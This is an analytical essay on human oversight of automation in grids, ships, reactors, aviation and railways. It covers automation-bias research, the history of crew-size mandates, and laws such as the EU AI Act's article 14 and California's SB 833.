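*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) measured how well people supervise an imperfect machine. In a simple flight simulation, 24 adults steered with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks by hand while software monitored four gauges and corrected faults. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults, and participants had ten seconds to catch each one the software missed.

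For some participants the software caught the same number of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block, either 14 or nine. For others it alternated between the two levels. People with the alternating software soon caught more than 80% of the faults it missed, while people with the steady software caught far fewer, even when it missed seven in every block. The software's consistency therefore seems to have reduced people's vigilance more than its accuracy did. In the last 20 minutes the researchers switched the automation off. The people who had used the steady software improved but still caught fewer faults than the others.

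*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), the journal version, covered 40 people and found that the gap opened after about 20 minutes. It also found that people detected faults very efficiently when they had nothing to do except watch the gauges, so a rule that keeps a supervisor free of other duties might help. But the software in the 1992 experiment missed at least two faults every ten minutes, whereas a reactor operator may wait years for a serious one.

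Newer research examines automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra effort or if they already viewed AI favourably.

Licensed operators may do better than that, since they know the work and have more to lose. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. All four studies that found no bias tested specialists on tasks that resembled their own jobs. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that people at the US Military Academy were less prone to automation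 bias than the general public.

Expertise doesn't remove the problem. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, Stein concludes from evidence in aviation, medicine and nuclear power that experts check less and consider fewer explanations when they use a highly accurate system, and then become less likely to notice when it fails. Stein writes about risk assessment and regulatory review, so the warning applies to the officials who approve a plant without operators as well as to the operators.

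There is still little evidence from real control rooms, because AI advice is new there. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) discusses its use at TenneT, which runs the Dutch transmission grid. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes one such tool, GridOptions, which suggests ways to prevent overloaded lines up to 24 hours ahead. The operators choose a plan and carry it out themselves. They have hours to compare the options, which puts them in a far better position than the operators in the Iberian blackout, who had 19 seconds.

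Operators who perform well on average with accurate advice may still be unable to cope with bad advice. Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a patient-monitoring simulation in which inaccurate AI was linked to bad decisions. The researchers recommend testing people and software together, with AI that performs well, moderately and badly. Grid companies could do this in the simulators they already use for training.

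### One supervisor, several ships

The IMO has not decided how many ships one remote master may command. In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) wrote that they knew of no published demonstration that one operator could acceptably supervise several vessels in realistic conditions. Most remote centres still assign one operator to each vessel.

The best experiment so far comes from *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024). In it, 32 people watched either one or three simulated vessels for 5 or 30 minutes. Each then handled two emergencies, one that the software announced and one that they had to notice themselves. People did worse with three vessels than with one, worse with 20 seconds to respond than with 60, and worse without software to help them decide.

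Surprisingly, the longer wait affected how bored people were but hardly affected their performance. Bainbridge's account would suggest a worse result, though a real watch lasts for hours. It was also unexpected that, although the participants were either trained navigators or video gamers, neither group did better. This weakens the case for credential rules, although a short simulation probably tests reactions more than seamanship.

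Man and Persson (2026), in *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries*, studied real ships and remote centres in the Nordic countries, with input from 44 maritime professionals. One company envisaged two navigators and an engineer supervising four to six vessels. At another company's centre, a backup operator watches the rest of the fleet when an emergency on one vessel occupies the first operator. Participants thought this arrangement might not work for a larger fleet. They also worried that an operator who switches between ships might mistakenly apply information about one ship to another.

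Alarms might not direct the operator to the right ship. Engineers on one ferry estimated that nearly half of its alarms were false, and engineers on another said a blackout could set off hundreds at once. Crews on board also notice some faults by sound or smell before any alarm goes off. Companies still have a strong reason to share operators among ships, because crews account for 50 to 60% of operating costs on short routes, according to one of the centres.

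A ratio of ships to operators that works on an ordinary day can fail badly when several ships need help at once. For *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues surveyed 47 ships' masters about times when a junior officer had called them to the bridge. In their most stressful cases, the masters needed an average of 3.1 minutes to get there and understand the situation, and had 8.1 minutes available.

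Suppose a software fault affects every ship under one remote supervisor, who deals with them one at a time. Let *s* be the minutes needed to understand each ship's situation and *a* the minutes needed to act. The supervisor needs *n*(*s* + *a*) minutes to deal with *n* ships. The table uses 3.1 minutes for *s*, an assumed two minutes for *a*, and a limit of 8.1 minutes before each ship is in serious trouble.

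| Ships that fail together | Minutes until the supervisor has dealt with the last one | Extra minutes the last ship must stay safe by itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 10.2 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 15.3 | 7.2 |
| 6 | 30.6 | 22.5 |

Under the plan, two navigators would be responsible for up to six vessels, or up to three each. If all six failed at once, the navigators would deal with only two in time.

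The actual times could be shorter or longer. A remote supervisor doesn't have to walk to the bridge, but has no officer there to explain what happened. In their most stressful cases, masters rated the officer's handover effective 27 times out of 37, and the bridge alarms only 18 times. The masters reported the times from memory, and nine of the 47 said they would need five minutes in an emergency.

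Independent faults would rarely overlap. If each of three ships needs half an hour of help once every 100 hours, the chance that another ship needs help during that half hour is about 1%. The danger comes mainly from shared causes, such as a storm, a lost satellite link or a bad software update. A regulator who sets the number of ships per operator from the average workload would miss this danger.

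The table also suggests that the safe number of ships depends less on the supervisor's skill than on how long each ship can wait for attention. If a ship can hold its position safely for an hour, one person may be able to look after six. Christensen and colleagues built a system to give the operator more time. When something unusual appears on camera, an AI model selects one cautious manoeuvre, such as moving away from a fire, and the operator can override it immediately with a joystick. In tests on 40 harbour scenes, models that answered within ten seconds showed most of the scene understanding of slower models. The researchers also tried the system on the water. But a late response from the operator is acceptable only if the manoeuvre is safe, so safety now depends partly on the software.

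### A human to take the blame

Some critics argue that requiring a human who can't control the machine is worse than requiring no human. Ben Green reviewed 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people generally can't do the supervising these policies ask of them, and that the policies therefore give faulty systems a legitimacy they don't deserve. Green argues that an agency should have to show evidence that oversight works before using an algorithm.

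Green was writing about government decisions, such as those on sentencing and benefits, in which an error may never be discovered. A collision or a blackout is much harder to hide, so operators and regulators get clearer feedback. But Green's argument still applies to how regulators approve software. A regulator might accept software that is too unreliable to run alone because a licensed person will be watching it. If that person can't catch its errors, the public has less protection than the regulator thinks.

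The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame for an accident and protects the company and its technology. One of Elish's cases was Three Mile Island, where early accounts emphasised the operators' mistakes more than the confusing control room.

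Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* applies the idea to the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show, with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. The driver had plainly neglected the job, but Uber had designed it to consist of watching a car that mostly drove itself.

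The risk is greatest under a responsible-person rule, such as the MASS Code's rule that a master ashore answers for the ship. Htin warns that if a regulator demands a task no human can do reliably, a breach is almost inevitable. If six ships fail at once and the master responds to only one in time, a court might blame the master for the other five.

The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price distinguish nine roles that a human in the loop can play. The person may be there to correct errors, keep operations going in an emergency, slow a decision down, accept responsibility or preserve a job. Someone who fills one role well may be useless in another. A control-room operator who can't correct a fault in 19 seconds may still be essential for restarting the grid afterwards.

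They also argue that a human and a machine together form a new system that can fail in its own ways, and that the law should regulate the combination. Most operator mandates, including NERC's PER-003, regulate only the people. NuScale's staffing tests, which examined the crew and the control room together, are closer to what the three scholars want.

In a few settings, better rules wouldn't give a human control. *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain* (Albrecht, Braun and colleagues, 2025) points out that radio hardly works under water and that sound signals arrive late. Nobody on shore can therefore approve each decision of a distant underwater vehicle, even if the law requires it.

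### What can make control real

A supervisor who can't react fast enough to save a ship can still refuse to let it sail. Much of the value of having a legally liable human comes from decisions like this, which allow hours or days for thought. A master who might go to prison has a good reason to delay a voyage when a sensor is faulty, and an engineer who might lose a licence has a reason to report a dangerous shortcut. SOLAS forbids the owner or anyone else to prevent the master from making a decision that the master considers necessary for safety at sea.

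Refusal works only if the person knows about the fault and can risk annoying an employer. Man and Persson found that companies had barely defined who would have authority as control moves from ship to shore. Some navigators wanted people on board to keep control of manoeuvres, while a fleet engineer wanted the remote centre to have control from the start. In an emergency, such a disagreement could waste more time than the technology saves.

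Companies can also give people only the jobs they have time to do. Sharma and Pursiainen suggest letting machines act alone where people are too slow, having people supervise steady operation, and requiring their approval before a system restores service after a failure. In a major crisis, people would set the goals and limits. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge argued that engineers shouldn't build the plant if they can't make the automatic response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

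For slower failures, Bainbridge recommended letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in every shift or, if that is impractical, practise on a simulator. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training has to include general problem-solving as well as fixed responses. Operators at the most reliable plants may need the most training, since they get the least practice at work. Htin notes that US railway regulations already require training on the limitations of automatic train control.

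Aviation is the favourite example of training that works. Ocean Autonomy's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance* cites the airliner that landed on the Hudson River in 2009 after birds disabled both engines. Decades of work on cockpit design and simulator training helped the two pilots, who had only minutes to respond. The example supports relying on onboard crews more than on remote supervisors, because the two pilots were flying one aircraft from inside it, whereas shipping companies hope to have one person look after several ships from an office.

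Defenders of staffing minimums also argue that a required crew preserves the skill of running a plant by hand. That skill mattered when people had to restart the grid in Spain and Portugal. But a minimum preserves it only if the crew practices regularly. Operators who spend ten years watching screens may be no more able to run the plant than if the company had laid them off.

Real control can also cost far more than nominal control. If a proper check of a grid command takes two minutes, one operator can check 30 an hour. The same operator could approve 300 an hour without breaking PER-003. The company would need ten operators at a time to check all 300 properly, or it would have to issue far fewer commands. A mandate would therefore slow AI down considerably if it required proper checks, but not if it required only a person at the desk.

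### Signs of real and nominal control

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), approval is little more than a formality unless reviewers have usable evidence, enough time to study it, permission to intervene, and a practical way to change the outcome. An inspector can check most of these conditions without understanding the AI system in detail.

| What to check | Sign of real control | Sign of nominal control |
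|---|---|---|
| Errors planted in simulator exercises | Operators catch most of them | Operators approve them |
| Time spent on each approval | Longer for unusual or risky decisions | A few seconds for everything |
| Drills without automation | Regular, with the crew that is actually on shift | Rare, or only for new staff |
| Several units failing together | The company has timed it and keeps enough reserve staff | The company has tested one failure at a time |
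| Stopping the system | Operators have done it on their own authority | Operators must ask a manager first |

Override rates are useful but easy to misread. In the earlier example, a careful operator would question about 21 recommendations in 1,000. An operator who never questions any may be approving everything blindly, or may have software that rarely gives reason for doubt. Planted errors help distinguish these cases. They should be planted in a simulator because, as Bainbridge warned, operators who met artificial faults in the live system would stop trusting it.

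Records of past stops may be the most revealing evidence of whether an operator can control the system. An inspector can check who stopped the system, how long it took, and whether the company later praised or punished that person. If operators had to phone a manager first, the manager was in control, and the law may not require that manager to hold a licence.

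## How operator mandates are loosened or removed, and how long it takes

A regulator who finds that a required operator no longer controls anything can either insist on more staff and better training or relax the requirement. Outright repeal is rare. Mandates more often weaken in one of nine other ways, most of which need no legislative vote.

| Route | Example | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Single exemption | A US coal mine petitions to use a different method | The regulator |
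| Optional second rulebook | Part 53 for new reactors | The regulator |
| Redefining "operator" | Reactor operators who hold a general licence without applying | The regulator, and a court if someone sues |
| Moving the human off site | A ship's master who works ashore under the MASS Code | The flag state, and the ports the ship visits |
| More units per person | Three people for NuScale's 12 reactors | The regulator |
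| Another regulator or flag | A shipowner registers in a country that accepts a smaller crew | The new flag state |
| Emergency waiver | Grid operators' certificates during the 2020 pandemic | The regulator, within days |
| Weak enforcement | A Shaanxi mine where nobody took the required gas readings by hand | Nobody, until an inspector notices |
| A duty that lapses | No examination of a surface metal mine that no miner enters | The owner alone |

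An emergency waiver is the fastest formal way to loosen a mandate. In March 2020, a week after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, FERC and NERC announced that they would accept the coronavirus as a valid reason for not obtaining or renewing the certificates that PER-003 requires. The relief lasted until the end of the year. It helped companies keep experienced operators working but did not allow software to replace them.

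A recent railway waiver does replace human work. The World Socialist Web Site's *US railroad CSX plans to reduce human track inspections following government waiver* (2026) describes a plan by CSX, a large freight railway, to rely more on automated inspection. The outlet opposes the plan and argues that the machines should supplement human inspectors.

An exemption can also end after decades, which is a risk for a company that designs a plant around one. For about 40 years, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let some pilots fly Cessna Citation 500-series jets alone, although the aircraft were certified for two pilots. The agency withdrew that permission in September 2026, affecting roughly 1,250 aircraft, according to *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026). The German report *FAA verwirft Sonderregelung für Citation-Jets* (2026) attributes the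 withdrawal to widespread breaches of the exemption's conditions and to fatal accidents.

Transport has the best record of what happens when technology threatens a legally required job, because crews on ships, aircraft and trains have been shrinking for decades.

### Radio officers

Governments began requiring ships to keep a radio watch after the *Titanic* sank in 1912. In the 1980s, SOLAS still required large cargo ships to carry a radio officer who could use Morse code. A ship in trouble depended on someone within range listening at the right moment.

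In 1979 the IMO decided to develop a better distress system. Satellites that detect distress beacons first helped save lives in 1982, and the countries running them declared the network operational in 1985. A deck officer could now call for help by pressing a button, and a beacon could float free of a sinking ship and transmit automatically.

Governments added the Global Maritime Distress and Safety System to the SOLAS convention in 1988 and phased it in between February 1992 and February 1999. A ship that installed the equipment early could sail without a radio officer from 1992. American ships still needed radio operators until 1996, when Congress lifted a separate requirement from a 1934 law.

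The radio officers' unions objected that someone on board had to be able to repair the equipment. In response, the treaty gave shipowners three options: duplicate equipment, maintenance ashore or a technician on the ship. Ships on long voyages needed two of these, so owners could avoid carrying a technician by choosing the other two. Most early alerts from the new system were false, but it replaced the radio officer because it was better than a person with a Morse key at the main job, reaching help from anywhere at sea. Ships must still carry someone with a radio certificate, but a deck officer can hold it.

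### The third person in the cockpit

From 1948, US rules required a flight engineer on airliners above 80,000 pounds. The engineer watched the engines, fuel and electrical systems from a separate panel. In 1965 the FAA replaced the weight threshold with an assessment of the crew's workload, and in 1967 it certified the Boeing 737 for two pilots.

The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main US pilots' union, still wanted three people in the cockpit. Its agreement with United Airlines kept a third crew member on the airline's 737s until the early 1980s, long after the law had stopped requiring one.

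ALPA threatened a national stoppage over crew size on the Boeing 757 and 767 and a new version of the DC-9. In March 1981 President Reagan appointed a three-member task force to settle the dispute. It reported in July that two pilots could fly these aircraft safely and that safety did not justify adding a third person. ALPA accepted the result. Boeing had already begun building 767s with three-person cockpits and had to convert about 30 of them to two-person cockpits.

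The task force could decide in four months because two-pilot jets had been carrying passengers for over 15 years and both sides had agreed on who would judge. But the decision did not remove flight engineers from older aircraft, whose certification still required them. Many kept their jobs until airlines retired the planes.

### A lone officer on the bridge at night

In the early 1990s the IMO let flag states test whether the officer on watch could serve as the only lookout after dark. Ships in the trials needed suitable bridges and an alarm that would summon help if the officer stopped responding. Several northern European governments took part. Seafarers' unions and some other governments opposed the idea because, if a lone officer fell asleep, the ship might hit something before anyone woke.

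When governments rewrote the Standards of Training, Certification and Watchkeeping (STCW) convention in 1995, they let the officer be the only lookout by day in good conditions, but still required a second person at night. Trials of a sole lookout at night ended without changing that requirement. Radar tracked large ships well but could miss small wooden or plastic boats, and supporters of the change could not show that the alarm was as good as a second person.

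Many ships broke the rule anyway. In 2004 Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch reviewed 66 accidents and near misses and found that a third of the groundings involved a tired officer alone on the bridge at night. Because enforcement was weak, some owners had been able to use the smaller crews that the IMO had refused to allow, and the accidents supported the IMO's decision.

### Two people on an American freight train

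The average US train crew shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, when no federal rule set its size. An engineer drives the train, and a conductor manages the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns.

In July 2013, a parked oil train that had a one-person crew rolled downhill into Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and killed 47 people. *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (11th Cir. 2026) describes what followed.

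| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2016 | The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) proposes a two-person minimum |
| May 2019 | The FRA withdraws it and tries to block state crew laws as well |
| 2021 | A federal appeals court strikes down the withdrawal |
| April 2024 | The FRA issues a two-person rule, which takes effect in June |
| August 2026 | A second appeals court upholds the rule by two votes to one |

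In 2019 the FRA justified its decision by saying that accident data did not show one-person crews to be less safe. By 2024 it still had no proof that they were, but it treated the uncertainty as a reason for caution. The Eleventh Circuit accepted this reasoning because an agency may regulate without first-rate statistics if it explains itself reasonably. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation, which supported the railways in court, stresses the same gap in the evidence and argues in *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* that one-person crews have been operating safely.

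Some of the FRA's evidence was weak. It cited a rise of more than 40% in the rate of accidents caused by human error between 2013 and 2022, but most trains had at least two people aboard throughout, so the rise is little evidence about the safety of one-person crews. Its better argument was that a lone engineer can't stay at the controls and also walk back to set a hand brake on a freight train, which can now be nearly three miles long.

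The rule lets small railways that don't carry hazardous materials switch to one person by notifying the FRA and meeting some safety conditions. Large railways need approval, which the FRA grants if one person would be "as safe or safer". The agency normally decides within 120 days. The court discounted the railways' estimate of their labour costs partly because they might get such approvals, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law.

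The Trump administration defended the rule in court, although officials in Trump's first term had withdrawn the proposal. BLET, the locomotive engineers' union, publicly thanked the president for defending it. The unions now want Congress to write the requirement into law, because a later administration could reverse a regulation. In May 2026 a Republican-led House committee voted 54 to 11 to add the requirement to a transport bill, with Trump's support. Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel* (2026) links that support to efforts to win union votes in the midterm elections. Railways said the wider bill would cost billions.

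The measure then stalled in the Senate. *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language* (Ogozalek and Marquette, 2026) reported that a committee chair was leaning against attaching it to an extension of the existing transport law. After the Democrats' gains in November, the senator preparing to lead the Commerce Committee called it "absolutely" a priority (Datoc and Sivak, 2026, *Rail safety legislation within reach for Senate Democrats*).

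Rio Tinto began running driverless iron ore trains in Western Australia in 2018, on its own railway through thinly populated country. The project was several years late, mainly because the software was hard to build. The safety regulator approved it in May 2018, and the first delivery followed within about two months.

### One pilot during the cruise

EU rules require two pilots at the controls of every jet airliner. Between 2019 and 2022, Airbus and Dassault asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to let one pilot rest during the cruise, and the change could have come as soon as 2027, according to Travel Tomorrow. Both pilots would still be present for take-off and landing.

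*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), a study EASA commissioned from Dutch and German aerospace centres, compares one pilot flying alone for two to two and a half hours with the normal crew of two. It draws on surveys, interviews and experiments in A320 and A350 simulators.

A second pilot takes about 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague has become ill, and can spot odd behaviour or ask a question. The sensors reviewed were less accurate than a second pilot. The resting pilot could also be groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking, although simulator tests with a small number of crews found no drop in performance. A rule could keep that pilot away from the controls for those 35 minutes, but participants doubted that anyone would obey it in an emergency. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet breaks, which is about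 as long as one pilot is planned to fly alone. Nobody had found a full substitute for two pilots checking each other's work.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated", but they did not find the idea dangerous. The researchers couldn't judge some planned systems because the manufacturers had not supplied details. They also expected little economic benefit unless regulators let pilots work longer shifts.

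Pilots' unions had campaigned against the change. ECA, the European pilots' association, warned that commercial pressure could distort certification, as it believes happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. In *Safety Starts With 2*, the ITF demands at least two pilots at every stage of every flight. The study gave EASA a technical reason to wait, and the agency postponed its next decision from 2027 to 2030, according to Aviacionline's *EASA Delays Decision on Reduced-Crew Operations to 2030*.

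EASA now wants manufacturers to prove new cockpit technology on flights with two pilots first. This produces evidence safely, but the delay may also slow the technology's development. Dubois suggests in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe* that without regulators' support, projects such as Airbus's DragonFly may remain in research for years. If so, the law is delaying both *M*, the date the machine is ready, and *L*, the date the requirement ends.

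### How many years the law added

The table applies the formula max(0, *L* − *M*) to these cases and to the reactors and ships described earlier. Official processes have clear dates, but *M* is often a guess.

| Case | Official process | Estimated *M* | Uncertainty in *M* | Years added by law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio officers, international rule | 1979 to 1992 | 1985 to 1992 | Several years | 0 to 7 |
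| Radio officers, US ships | 1979 to 1996 | 1985 to 1992 | Several years | 4 to 11 |
| Third crew member on the Boeing 767 | March to July 1981 | 1982 | Small | 0 |
| Second lookout at night | Early 1990s to 1995; rule kept | 1990, or not yet | Decades | 0 to 36 so far |
| Second person on US freight trains | 2016 to 2024; rule created | About 2021 | Large and disputed | 0 to 2.5 so far |
| Second pilot in the cruise | 2019 to 2030 or later | 2027 at the earliest | Large | 0 to 3 if the decision comes in 2030 and permits it |
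| NuScale's crew of three | 2015 to 2021 | No plant built | Large | 0 |
| Reactors under Part 53 | 2019 to 2026 | No plant running | Large | 0 so far |
| Cargo ships under a binding code | 2017 to 2032 or later | Unknown; 2028 assumed | Very large | 4 on that assumption |

The date for trains assumes that one-person crews became practical on the main lines once railways had finished installing automatic braking in December 2020. Counting from then would overstate the delay caused by the federal rule, which began only in June 2024. Before that, union contracts and some state laws kept the second person aboard. Union contracts also kept a third person in the cockpit of United's 737s for about 14 years, and the law added nothing to that delay.

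A slow process doesn't always cause a delay. Part 53 took seven years but was ready before any reactor that could use its lightest requirements. The change for radio officers went less smoothly in the United States because two laws required them, and governments had changed only one by 1992.

### Which rules last

Unions fought all five transport changes, so their opposition alone can't explain which rules survived. Treaty protection doesn't explain it either, since treaties protected the rules requiring radio officers and night lookouts, and only the lookout rule survived. Treaties do slow change and limit it to what enough governments will accept.

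A recent accident has more effect, though not always quickly. The FRA took up crew size within a month of the Lac-Mégantic accident, but it didn't issue a rule until almost 11 years later. Public support helped keep the issue under consideration. The FRA received about 13,500 comments on its 2022 proposal, and more than 98.5% favoured it. Such comments reflect how well supporters organise and are poor evidence on safety.

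The clearest difference is in how many people would have remained. Removing the radio officer still left a ship with several officers, and removing the flight engineer still left an aircraft with two pilots. The lookout, train and cruise proposals would each have left one person alone at the controls. Radio officers and flight engineers also did specific tasks that a machine could take over and engineers could test. A second pilot or a lookout is there partly to catch whatever the other person misses, which is much harder to specify.

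Five cases are too few to prove this pattern, and none of them shows how a regulator would treat the removal of the last person. That step might be harder than going from two people to one, because nobody would be there to improvise. It might also be easier, because much of the case against a lone pilot rests on illness, sleepiness and toilet breaks, which don't matter if the aircraft needs no pilot. Rio Tinto went straight to trains with nobody aboard, although on a private railway where an accident would endanger few people.

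### Whether competition would speed up the law

None of the transport cases involved a government that feared falling behind a rival. The companies mostly stood to save on wages, and they lost little from a few years' delay compared with what Davidson and Hadshar expect a country to lose from delay in a race to build robots. Mandates may therefore be loosened or removed faster in such a race than they were in transport.

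US law already requires agencies to waive navigation and vessel-inspection laws when the Secretary of Defense finds this necessary to address an immediate harm to military operations. Such a waiver could arguably cover the fixed crew numbers that the Coast Guard can't change by itself. But because it depends on an immediate military need, it would be a poor basis for investing in a commercial fleet.

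Ordinary rulemaking is harder to rush. Even under Executive Order 14300, the NRC appears to have missed its deadline for the microreactor rules. Courts can also overturn a rushed decision. The FRA abandoned its crew rule in 2019 but had to start again two years later, after judges found that it had not properly answered safety concerns or given the public fair notice.

Political alliances may matter as much as competition. The same administration that pressed the NRC to license reactors faster also defended a minimum crew for trains. It wanted both more electricity for AI and railway workers' votes. A government in an AI race might waive rules for power plants and chip factories but keep them for ships or mines, where organised workers have more influence and waiving the rules would help AI less directly.

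Faster AI progress could increase the delay the law adds. Suppose a regulator begins a seven-year process in 2026 and finishes in 2033. If machines can do the job in 2036, the rule adds no delay. If AI brings that date forward to 2029, the same process adds four years, more than the couple of years Cotra allows for. For her estimate to hold, the government would have to finish by about 2031, or start before it knew the machines would work.

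## Laws that require human control of AI itself

When a government relaxes an operator mandate, a general law on AI may still require a human to oversee the software. The European Union has such a law, although the relevant duties don't start until December 2027. California's legislature considered two bills of this kind and passed neither. Montana passed a law in 2025, but it is much weaker than its first draft.

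### What article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act places its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Under article 14, the provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
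- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it at all
- stop it, with a button or something similar, so that it comes to rest in a safe state.

Article 26 requires the company that uses the system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article 14 nor article 26 requires the overseer to hold a licence or specifies where the overseer must be. For facial recognition and similar systems, article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, so the drafters could also have set a number of overseers for power grids.

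National market surveillance authorities enforce these duties. They can fine a large company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A provider of AI for critical infrastructure assesses its own system before selling it, without an outside inspector.

The two articles cover overseers' competence, their authority and a way to stop the system, so Htin is only partly right to object that the Act requires oversight without ensuring that people are capable of it. But the articles don't expressly require a company to test whether its overseers catch errors, and people who know about automation bias can still be prone to it.

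### Which grid systems count as high-risk

Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes AI that serves as a "safety component" in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) count a system as a safety component only if it directly protects the infrastructure from events that could physically harm people or property. Such a system might detect a dangerous fault or bring equipment to a safe stop.

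| AI system in the electricity supply | High-risk? | Main reason in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras, radar or drone controls that guard a site | Yes | They directly protect the infrastructure |
| Detecting anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdowns | Yes | Those functions are critical |
| Warning the control room of a likely outage | No | It is one precaution among several and can't act by itself |
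| Forecasting demand | No | Other systems handle safety |
| Forecasting imbalances between supply and demand | No | Any harm is indirect, even though errors can affect grid stability |
| Watching for cyberattacks | No | It serves only cybersecurity |

The second and third rows are hard to tell apart, because both systems spot trouble and leave the decision to an operator. A grid company whose operators approve each of the software's suggestions could therefore argue that the software only advises people and that article 14 doesn't apply. Yet rules on effective oversight would be most useful where operators approve suggestions without really reviewing them.

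The company would find it harder to exclude an AI system that ran the whole control room, because it would have to handle faults and emergencies. The company's case would be stronger if the AI only chose the cheapest power stations while conventional relays protected the network. Under the draft, assessors are to consider whether a backup could prevent the harm.

The rule also applies only to companies that a national government has designated as critical under a 2022 directive. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that the same system falls outside the rule if a company without that status uses it.

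### Reactors, ships, mines and fabs

Annex III covers almost nothing in the other industries. The European Commission excludes AI safety components in nuclear energy production because other laws govern nuclear plants, though AI in a plant's electrical equipment could be covered. It also says that "road traffic" doesn't include waterways. The Act lists EU law on marine equipment in a part of Annex I where article 14 doesn't apply directly. Instead, the Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes further rules for that equipment.

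Annex III of the AI Act doesn't mention mines or chip factories, but their machines may come under the EU's machinery regulation. A 2026 amendment moved that regulation to the part of Annex I that also lists marine equipment. According to the online guide *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must now add the Act's high-risk requirements to the machinery rules, and they must apply by August 2028.

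Those requirements include article 14, so a maker of driverless trucks might have to design them for human oversight. But the list of provisions to be copied leaves out article 26, which makes the user assign a competent overseer. Software that schedules a whole mine or production line but isn't a safety component of any machine would probably come under neither set of rules.

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into many regulated products start on 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

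Systems already in use on the first of those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private utility could therefore install a system in November 2027 and run it for years without complying with article 14.

### California's two attempts

State senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 833 in February 2025. The first version, reproduced in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 833* (2025), was a one-sentence statement of intent.

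| Version | What it would have done |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Announced a later ban on AI making or carrying out plans for critical infrastructure "without human oversight" |
| March 2025 | Made state agencies monitor AI in real time and approve each action first, except where the pause would destabilise an existing system |
| Early July 2025 | Also made any organisation whose conduct could affect critical infrastructure report AI accidents, some within four hours |
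| 17 July 2025 | Dropped the reports, and let agencies review actions periodically if prior approval was "substantially disruptive" |

The last exception would have covered much of the most important automation. A controller that adjusts power stations every four seconds sends 21,600 signals a day, too many for anyone to approve individually. The agency's own staff would have decided whether approval was too disruptive. They would still have had to watch the system in real time, around the clock if it ran continuously, although the bill required each agency to designate only one trained employee.

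The later version of SB 833 would have covered a state department that runs dams but not a private power company, mine or fab. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025) treats the state's main grid operator as if it were an agency. The operator is a non-profit corporation, so the bill might not have applied to the control room where oversight of AI would matter most.

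Enforcement was also weak, because agencies would have assessed themselves and sent a summary to the state's Department of Technology. When the department asked state bodies whether they used high-risk automated systems to make decisions about people, all 198 that replied said no. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found this hard to reconcile with agencies' growing use of AI.

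The bill had almost no political opposition. LegiScan's *CA SB833* (2025) lists votes of 37 to 0 in the Senate and 15 to 0 in an Assembly committee. Cost was a more obvious problem, as the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 833* (2025) estimated that agencies might together spend tens of millions of dollars a year. That committee postponed a hearing in August 2025. According to CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025), the bill was held in committee on 13 August 2026. The session then ended without a final vote.

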